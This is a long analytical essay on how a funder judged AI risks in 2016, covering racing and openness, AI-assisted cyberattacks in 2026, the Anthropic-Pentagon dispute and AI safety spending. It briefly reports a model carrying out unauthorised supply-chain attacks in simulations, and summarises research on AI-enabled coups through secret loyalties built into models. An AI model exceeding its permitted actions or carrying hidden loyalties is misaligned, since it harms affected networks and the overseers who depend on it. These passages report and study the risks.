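*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which Bostrom published in *Global Policy* in 2017, gave the most careful account of how racing undermines safety. Bostrom supposes that a developer needs six more months to design, install and test a control method after the rest of its AI is working. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and still be ahead. If a less careful rival is only three months behind, the developer that stops to do the work loses the lead, and possibly any influence over what happens next.

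Safety measures that reduce performance create the same difficulty. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of the others can use it. Bostrom thought the loss of performance might need to last only until somebody found a more efficient method, but even a temporary handicap could decide a close race.

He also expected the danger to grow with the number of competitors, because a large enough group will probably contain at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is then 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Agreements could lower these figures, and fear of being overtaken could raise them.

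### Why spreading AI widely can make the race worse

One proposed way to prevent a dictator or a single company from controlling powerful AI is to give it to everybody. Elon Musk offered this as a reason for founding OpenAI, which in 2016 was a nonprofit research company. Bostrom quoted him as saying that if everyone has AI powers, no one person or small group can have "AI superpower".

Bostrom tested the idea by separating two problems. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the *political problem* is how to ensure that the people such systems empower use them for the common good. By openness he mainly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which helps with the political problem. But developers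 who share the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. The leader then has less room to pause or accept a slower, safer system, which makes the control problem harder.

Openness may not always prevent a small group from taking over either. Closed development strongly favours large organisations, because each developer has to make every discovery itself. If research is shared, a small team can build on everyone else's ideas and might supply the last missing insight. If enough computing power were already available to exploit it, the team could gain a decisive lead. Whether openness disperses power therefore depends partly on whether progress turns out to be limited by hardware or by ideas, and Bostrom did not think anyone knew which.

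He also did not think that dispersed power was always safer. If a cheap engineered organism could devastate the natural environment and no affordable defence existed, each additional independent group able to make it would raise the chance that someone released it, by accident or on purpose. Karnofsky had classed both tyranny and terrorism as misuse, but Musk's remedy protects people from tyrants while making terrorism easier.

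The main argument for openness on the control side is that outsiders can check a developer's work. Bostrom found this plausible because it is easier to deceive oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are tested all the time. He tentatively concluded that developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals and plans, but that sharing code and scientific results could be harmful late in the race. Sharing them early does less harm, since the information would probably have spread by the late stages anyway. But a developer's promise to share isn't credible if it keeps the right to stop sharing later.

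A funder deciding whether to support an open AI project in 2016 would have needed to make all these judgements. If it had asked only whether the project reduced "AI risk", it could have counted the protection against a monopoly on AI and overlooked the tighter race between developers.

### A field without a home

Dewey said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" of AI strategy. He wanted people who knew about geopolitics, global governance, technology policy and the history of transformative technologies, and who understood machine learning well enough to follow developers' forecasts. He knew of no academic discipline that already trained such people. Open Philanthropy's activities, which he called "pretty scattered and experimental", were funding the Future of Humanity Institute, talking to government bodies, think tanks and companies, and making a few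 grants to see who turned out to be productive.

Dewey had a much clearer plan for misalignment. Machine learning departments already contained people with the right skills, so a funder could support professors, who would take on students, and could also pay for workshops where these researchers could meet. He had specific topics in mind for them, including *reward learning*, in which a system learns what people want by interacting with them, and *reliability*, which means behaving as intended in situations that training did not cover.

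The difference also affected how Open Philanthropy could judge its progress. Nobody can know whether a catastrophe would have happened without a particular grant, so Dewey proposed tracking the growth and quality of the relevant fields instead. That is feasible for machine learning, where one can count papers, students and workshops, but much harder for a field whose members have no common training and no agreed place to publish.

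A funder in this position will naturally do more of the work it knows how to do. That can be sensible, because tractability is one of the criteria, but it is little evidence of which danger is larger. Open Philanthropy's staff writing had a similar emphasis in later years. Most of the pieces in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which runs to 2024, concern misalignment or when transformative AI will arrive. One of the few exceptions is a 2019 post by Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel on careers in information security, written partly because well-resourced attackers might try to steal AI companies' technology. The list is only a selection and does not measure grants, but it contains no major study of rivalry between states or of nuclear deterrence.

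### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks have become the easiest to observe of the dangers on Open Philanthropy's 2015 list. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help.

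Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

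The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, a few hundred dollars would be a very low price for work that otherwise requires skilled people, the kind of change Steinhardt had feared.

Criminals were already using AI by then, though less impressively. In September an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Software makers were issuing patches at a record rate at that point, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September.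 It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The role of open models supports Bostrom's warning that spreading AI widely has a downside. But the NCSC also wrote that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI had made familiar crimes faster and cheaper. This is good evidence that AI makes dangerous skills easier to obtain, which is the early part of the misuse mechanism, but it is not yet evidence of the permanent, worldwide damage that made misuse a top priority for Karnofsky.

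An AI's hacking skill can also contribute to both misuse and accidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Funding work to make computer networks harder to break into may therefore reduce both risks.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the control of AI

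People who worried about misuse in 2016 mostly imagined users whom almost everyone would oppose, but the most important dispute about misuse in 2026 has been between an American company and its own government. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded it from military contracts.

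On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had held that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

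In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

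The government and an AI company can each argue that the other has too much power. A company's refusal is one of the few checks on surveillance if the government may use AI for any purpose, but letting companies set conditions on how the armed forces use AI gives unelected executives a say in national defence. Karnofsky assumes an answer to the question of who should hold this power when he uses the phrase "in the wrong hands". Dewey's broader definition at least makes clear that a lawful government or a respectable company could misuse a lead in AI. Technical grants cannot settle the question, which calls for lawyers and political scientists, whom Open Philanthropy was still trying to find in 2017.

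The dispute also shows the limits of one developer's restraint. A government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can look for another, just as a careful laboratory in Bostrom's race can lose its place to a careless one. Competition between states adds to the pressure. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months, and China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns. Rival states are therefore already anticipating one another's capabilities, as Amodei feared, although a public warning is much less serious than a pre-emptive attack.

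Researchers have also worked out in more detail how a small group might take power. Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They note that a coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need that cooperation. The head of an AI project might also build secret loyalties into systems that other people then installed, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a few insiders.

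Their argument concerns future systems, and it adds a reason Karnofsky had left out for why such power could be permanent, which is that a ruler who does not depend on human supporters is much harder to remove. Their remedies included auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. This is much narrower than publishing a model for anyone to use, so it could guard against monopoly without letting every competitor catch up. Auditing a model for a hidden loyalty is technically similar to finding an unintended goal, so machine learning researchers funded to prevent accidents could do it too.

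## Counting what was already spent on AI safety

Karnofsky called the cause highly neglected in May 2016, but the main text of his posts gives no total for what the world was spending on it. He wrote that a few organisations worked on reducing the risks, that most of them had links to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. That description supports his judgement, but a funder can't use it to estimate what an extra million dollars would do. The 80,000 Hours formula needs a figure for what others already spend.

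### The figures a funder had in 2016

Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview had included a table of five organisations, with figures for two of them. The Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million for 2013, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The other three were new: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit to which Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants.

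The two known figures add up to about $2.2 million, but one is a budget, the other is income, and they come from different years. MIRI spent less than it raised in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute also studied dangers other than AI. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, an early 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, put the total at "well under $10 million a year".

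This rough estimate was probably good enough for the decision Karnofsky faced, because a single large foundation could have doubled the field's spending whether it was $2 million or $7 million. A more exact figure matters when a funder decides how much to give, or checks years later whether the cause is still neglected.

### Farquhar's estimate

The best-known total came out nine months after the decision, in Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Farquhar wrote it for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, republished it.

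Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects) from superintelligent machines. Some described their own work that way, and people in the field pointed him to others. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated that share from its list of projects.

He tried to count money in the year people did the work rather than the year a donor announced the grant. This matters most for the research grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. Universities take months to process money, so he assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

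That assumption produces much of the trend. Leaving aside a larger award for an Oxford strategy centre, these grants make up about $1.8 million of the 2016 total, which implies awards totalling about $4.8 million. If Farquhar had counted these grants in the year they were awarded, the total would have been about $8.1 million for 2015 and $4.8 million for 2016, and the field would have appeared to shrink in the year when most of the new researchers started work.

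He estimated companies' safety spending from staff time, because they did not give him budgets. He asked researchers inside and outside industry how much time particular people spent on safety, and assumed that a full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

His spreadsheet lists 45 programmes, and the 2016 column adds up to the published total:

| | 2016 spending | Share |
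|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.84m | 28% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | $1.60m | 24% |
| Future of Humanity Institute and its strategy centre | $1.20m | 18% |
| 37 smaller programmes | $1.92m | 29% |
| Total | $6.56m | |

The 37 smaller programmes averaged about $52,000 each, and most were university projects with Future of Life Institute grants.

The industry figure is the least certain of the four. It includes $1 million for DeepMind, the cost of just over three researchers for a full year. But Farquhar noted that most of DeepMind's three or four safety researchers had joined at the very end of 2016. If one of them worked all year and three worked for two months each, the cost was about $450,000. The cost per researcher is also a guess. If it were $600,000, the estimate of the three companies' spending would double and the field's total would rise by a quarter, for the same amount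 of research.

Farquhar warned of the same distortion. Several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and in his model such a move could make a person cost about ten times as much. Spending can therefore grow much faster than the amount of work. He acknowledged that a researcher might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere.

He called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess. For example, it includes $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, compared with $40,000 in 2016. The center had already spent $920,000 in 2015, so about a quarter of the forecast growth comes from counting this one organisation differently.

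The breakdown by subject is more useful to a funder than the forecast. About 71% of the 2016 money went to technical research and about 23% to strategy. The only programme in international relations was a small team at Yale, whose spending Farquhar guessed was $20,000. Rivalry between states was therefore far more neglected than the total for the whole field suggests, although Amodei had ranked its effect on nuclear deterrence among the most serious risks.

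### Work outside the total

Farquhar left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on verification, auditing and transparency by people who were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Verification means proving that a system has certain properties, and transparency means making its decisions understandable. He accepted that some of this mainstream computer science might be relevant, but found it much harder to assess and price.

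Counting even a small part of general AI research as safety work could have changed the total. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, the US National Science Foundation spent about $195 million in 2016 on the division that covers AI. If the division's three programmes received equal shares, the AI programme had about $65 million. If, for illustration, a tenth of that went on making AI systems more reliable or easier to understand, this one agency would have spent $6.5 million, as much as Farquhar counted for the whole field.

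Farquhar's narrow count fits Karnofsky's claim that few people were working specifically to reduce catastrophic risk. But Karnofsky's examples of useful work that could be done included robustness, transparency and verification. If a funder counts those subjects as useful work when judging tractability, it should also count the people already studying them when judging neglectedness. Using a broader scope for tractability than for neglectedness makes a cause look better than it is.

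Investors put about $5 billion into 658 deals with AI start-ups in 2016, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights that AI Impacts reported but had not checked. That is roughly 760 times Farquhar's estimate of spending on AI safety.

The two figures measure different things. Farquhar estimated the cost of research in a single year, whereas a start-up may spread the money it raises over several years and spend much of it on sales and offices. CB Insights also included firms that only applied existing AI to advertising, finance or health care. But it left out robotics hardware companies, and its count of equity deals excluded government grants and research that companies such as Google funded themselves. Because these errors run in both directions, the ratio shows only that the gap was very large.

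The effect of an extra grant depends on how much funding safety researchers already have. Investment in AI matters only indirectly, because it may bring dangerous systems sooner or create new kinds of system that each need their own safety work.

### Why a small total matters

If returns diminish logarithmically, every doubling of spending does the same amount of good:

> good done by a grant = good done by one doubling × log₂((existing spending + grant) ÷ existing spending)

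Adding $1 million to Farquhar's figure of $6.56 million raises spending by 15%, or about 0.20 of a doubling. Adding the same amount to a $100 million field raises it by 1%, or about 0.014 of a doubling. If a doubling is worth the same in both fields, the grant does about 14 times as much good in the smaller one.

This result depends on which work is counted. If including relevant work in mainstream computer science had brought the total to $50 million, the grant would have raised spending by only 2%, and the advantage over the $100 million field would have fallen from 14 times to twice.

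A funder also needs to know how much each doubling reduces the risk. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. With that guess and Farquhar's total, $1 million would reduce the risk by about 0.2%. A $100 million grant would amount to four doublings and reduce the risk by about 4%, 40 times the share assumed in the earlier illustration of expected lives saved.

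That last figure is hard to believe, because the field was too small to spend $100 million well in a year. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps two between them. The logarithmic rule works reasonably well for modest increases in funding, but it overestimates what a funder can achieve by multiplying a tiny field's budget all at once.

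### Whether the field was small for a good reason

80,000 Hours cautioned that people may have stayed away for a good reason, such as that little useful could be done. By this calculation, the advantage of being small would disappear if extra work on AI risk was 14 times less likely to help than extra work in the $100 million field, a possibility that spending figures cannot rule out.

Karnofsky instead attributed the shortage to academia, where he thought the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little cultural or institutional incentive to engage with the risks. He also saw little dedicated technical work relative to the number of open technical questions. The 2015 overview said that very little of the existing attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that the Future of Life Institute had received requests for far more money than it had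 to give.

This suggests that experts had not tried and failed. An unexplored field might offer easy discoveries, but the problem might also have been too hard for anyone to make progress on in 2016. The case for tractability therefore had to rest on the specific research problems that Karnofsky thought people could work on.

### Philanthropic spending in 2025 and 2026

Spending has since grown beyond anything Farquhar forecast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August of that year alone, it committed $352 million, more than 50 times Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research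 organisation called Resolution, was 24 times that estimate.

The broadest recent count of donors is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest covering eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Open Philanthropy accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the numbers are rough. The $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling its growth over six months, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on its early grants. The totals also count some money twice because the funders give to one another.

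At least one entry looks too high for AI safety funding alone. The bulletin lists $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the fund gave about $34 million across all its causes, of which 86%, or about $29 million, went to AI.

Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The scenario model in PierreChuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) starts from $220 million for "strict" AI safety philanthropy in 2025, which is less than Open Philanthropy's own broader figure for that year.

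| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, letter | Its own technical safety grants | $157m | no figure |
| PierreChuzeville | All philanthropy, strict definition | $220m | no figure |
| Coefficient Giving, update | Its own technical, security and field-building grants | $351m | over $1bn |
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | Eleven funders | about $550m | about $1.8bn |

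These totals mostly record what funders promised in a given year, so none of them is directly comparable with Farquhar's. In 2026 Open Philanthropy's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Under Farquhar's method, much of that money would count towards later years, so actual spending in 2026 is probably well below $1.8 billion.

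### Governments, companies and headcount

Governments have also become substantial funders. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' budgets together would count that $5 million twice.

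Staff numbers give a rough check. In 2025 the British institute had about 75 people working on AI safety, the European Union's AI Office about 50 and the American government's AI standards centre about 10. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per person, these staff would cost about $40 million a year, not counting research grants and large computing bills.

Company spending remains the hardest part to estimate. Based on team sizes and salaries, the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, together cost an estimated $19 million to $54 million a year around 2023. That must be far too low now, since safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving. The three largest companies had about 85 technical safety researchers in 2025. At an illustrative $2 million each, they would cost $170 million a year. The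 cost per researcher was a weak point in Farquhar's estimate, and it now affects the total much more.

Counting people avoids the salary problem. By September 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations concerned with AI safety. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. But this count misses university researchers who work on safety without using the label. It includes only ten researchers from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one member would count 18. It also includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to a member of staff, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns transformative AI.

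### Whether AI safety is still neglected

AI safety is much less neglected now by the calculation that made it attractive in 2016. An extra $1 million would raise a budget of $1.8 billion by 0.06%, compared with 15% in 2016. If doubling the budget still did the same amount of good, the extra $1 million would achieve about 250 times less. Raising spending by 15% would now take about $270 million. A doubling may well be worth more in 2026, because the danger looks closer and researchers can study the systems that might cause it, but those are gains in importance and tractability rather than neglectedness.

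Open Philanthropy still considered the field underfunded in October 2025. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimated that the $9–15 billion philanthropists gave to address climate change in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the $168 million that Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, reported for its main programmes that year. Climate philanthropy was 54 to 89 times that $168 million.

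The same climate figure is only five to eight times the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, so the comparison has become much weaker in a short time. It was also never a complete test of neglect, because it ignores government and company spending and because the right ratio depends on how serious each risk is. The post was also an appeal for donors.

Safety funding is still small compared with investment in AI, though probably less so than in 2016. To keep the old ratio of 760 to one, AI start-ups would have to raise about $1.4 trillion in 2026, which is very unlikely, since Anthropic's entire valuation earlier in the year was close to $1 trillion (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). But safety funding of $1.8 billion is only 1% of $180 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than that on capital projects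 in 2025, much of it on data centres. AI safety is therefore still neglected relative to investment, but to rely on this comparison, a funder needs a reason to think that the amount of safety work required grows in line with investment.

A funder in 2026 would do better to look for specific funding gaps than to rely on the field's total funding. Coefficient Giving pointed to policy groups that need money from a particular kind of donor. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative funders, and a group working on European policy gains it from European funders. Many organisations also want no single donor to supply most of their budget. Open Philanthropy estimated that the grants it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures spent on AI safety. It had an interest in making that claim, but the reasons are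 plausible and explain how gaps can persist in a well-funded field.

The group of donors has changed more slowly than the amount they give. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* had all been in the field for years. Stock-market listings by AI companies could change that. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that it had said little about which issues the fund would support. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s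 Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, annual funding for strict AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $920 million. The timing and size of the jump are very uncertain. Open Philanthropy expected to commit more in 2026 than the model projects for the whole field in 2027, although Open Philanthropy defines the field more broadly. If anything like this happens, money will be the least neglected part of the problem. Much of the money will also depend on the share prices of the companies whose systems the recipients are supposed to check.

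## Asking whether government, industry or other donors would act

A donor who pays for work that somebody else was about to fund achieves very little, however neglected the field looked on the day of the grant. The 80,000 Hours formula counts only what others already spend, so a funder must also forecast what they will spend later. One way to include the forecast is

> value of a grant = (1 − p) × value of the work + p × value of what the displaced funder does instead

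A grant may do less good than it appears to if another funder would have paid for the same work in time for it to matter. On Farquhar's figures, $1 million did about 14 times as much good in AI safety in 2016 as in a field with $100 million. If the displaced funder does nothing useful with the money it saves, and nobody would have replaced the money in the larger field, that advantage disappears when the chance of replacement in AI safety is about 93%. If the displaced funder instead spends the money on something nearly as valuable, the grant loses little even when replacement is certain. A funder therefore has to be very confident that others will act before this consideration alone outweighs the case for a small field.

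In his May 2016 post, Karnofsky considered whether governments, companies or other donors would act, but he gave each only a few lines. Much of the evidence for checking his claims appeared later.

### The American government

Karnofsky wrote that some government funders were interested but appeared to "operate under heavy constraints", without saying what the constraints were. On 3 May 2016, three days before his post, the White House announced a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Over the summer it helped run five public workshops, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and 161 people and organisations answered its request for comments.

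The result was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control and even cause extinction. It concluded that these long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy". In a covering letter, two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match the broad intelligence of humans within 20 years.

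A person could accept both this forecast and Karnofsky's. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance over the same period, and his definition included systems well short of general intelligence. The disagreement was over how much to do about an unlikely event.

The council argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and put some money into research on longer-term capabilities. This argument is reasonable for regulation, since there was no superintelligent system to regulate, but weaker for research. An agency concerned only with the systems of 2016 has little reason to study whether a far more capable one would resist being switched off. The Future of Humanity Institute had told the White House that this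 question was one of four topics ready for funding.

The government had money for such work. It spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. Farquhar's estimate for the entire AI safety field was a little over half of 1% of the 2016 figure. The government's priorities seem to have been the main constraint. President Obama told *Wired* that if general intelligence did approach, over three decades or five, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

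MIRI was more hopeful, and called the council's conclusions "very promising" because the council acknowledged the debate and recommended some long-term research. But the council's formal recommendation was for basic and long-term AI research in general, which could as easily make AI more powerful as make it safer. In June, the council had also commissioned a plan for federal research, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The administration chose jobs as the subject of a further report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which the White House published in December with contributions from its economic and domestic policy staff. Karnofsky had ranked job loss lower partly because he thought it less neglected, and the government's decision to study it supported that view.

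These documents support his judgement about the American government. They are no evidence about any other, and he offered none himself.

### Companies and the founding of OpenAI

Karnofsky reported that some private laboratories had expressed informal interest in the risks, although he thought the field's incentives were weak. OpenAI had already opened in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and the stated goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI to develop and share good practice. But by Farquhar's count, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had only five or six safety researchers between them at the end of 2016.

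Economics gives a reason to expect companies to do too little. The National Science and Technology Council pointed out that everyone benefits from basic research, but only the firm that does it bears the cost. It cited studies suggesting that spending on research and development was between a quarter and a half of the best level for economic growth. The problem is worse for safety research, because a company that prevents a global catastrophe also protects its competitors and several billion people who are not its customers. Berger and Oehlsen also relied on this argument about weak commercial incentives in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Open Philanthropy's later account of its strategy.

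But companies have a commercial reason to do some safety research. Alex Kozak of X, a research company that grew out of Google, told the White House that safety problems identified by researchers at Google and elsewhere were the right ones to study for "better and safer real-world products". One of these problems was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. A company has good reason to fix that robot because it is a poor product, and the same fault is a small example of a system pursuing the wrong objective.

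So p was probably high for research that makes products work better. It was lower for research on failures that appear only in much more powerful systems, and lower still for research that might persuade a company not to release something. Karnofsky made one judgement for the whole cause, but a separate judgement for each kind of work would have been a better guide to grantmaking.

The comments sent to the White House also show how easily each party could expect another to act. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cited OpenAI as evidence that the private sector was "ahead of the curve". Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that public funding could help the field tackle the problem early. Stephen Smith, replying for AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, wrote that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence, but he wanted the government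 to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. A government's request for comments naturally attracts requests for government money, so these replies are only modest evidence of a gap.

### Musk and the other donors

Elon Musk was the only private donor who had given on a large scale, paying for most of the Future of Life Institute's three-year grant programme. The first round drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview, while the institute planned to award about $6 million. Open Philanthropy helped evaluate the proposals and added $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but requests for nearly 17 times the planned sum suggest that Musk's money alone was not enough to fund every useful project.

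By May 2016, Musk was putting time and significant funding into OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. The other individual donors he had found either gave less or seemed to care about different aspects of the problem.

Musk's decision to fund OpenAI could count for or against further grants. He was still interested in the subject, and OpenAI might use his money for some of the same research. But universities and independent institutes had lost their largest donor, and a laboratory that builds AI is a poor substitute for outsiders who can criticise it. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but Musk left its board in 2018 and it created a profit-making arm the following year. A funder who had stayed away because OpenAI seemed to have the subject covered would have relied on an arrangement that lasted about three years.

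In the short run, other donors acted much as Karnofsky expected. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, also contributed, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). But no donor as large as Musk had taken his place.

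Little had changed by March 2019. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019) described Open Philanthropy as potentially the largest funder of AI oversight, with more than $110 million in grants. By then, donors had given about $583 million to AI-related causes since 2015, according to the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, but that money served many purposes besides reducing catastrophic risk. Of Karnofsky's three forecasts, the one about other donors held up longest.

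### What a patient donor can add

Karnofsky was least sure about the laboratories. One of his reservations was that several were well funded, that they and many researchers wanted to reduce the risks, and that they might end up pursuing "essentially all relevant angles", which would make his own plans superfluous. The 2015 overview had raised a similar worry about timing. If the largest risks were decades away, others might do the most important work once the danger was easier to see, making early efforts redundant or inefficient.

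He answered that philanthropy is good at giving support that others rarely give. A donor can back an unlikely but important possibility for 20 years, and can choose groups for their leaders and mission before they have results to show. Companies need profits sooner than that, and politicians have to win elections. AI researchers had a particular reason to want patient funding. They told the National Science and Technology Council that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to mature industrial use, and that funding for AI had risen and collapsed before.

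Karnofsky wrote that there was ample precedent for this approach, but Open Philanthropy was still looking for examples of donors who had helped technical fields grow. A year later it published a set of examples, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, in which Muehlhauser (2017) looked most closely at bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology.

Until the 1960s American doctors were the recognised authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised new moral questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on these questions, but theologians and philosophers did, and foundations paid many of them. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the early money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation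 set up a second, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

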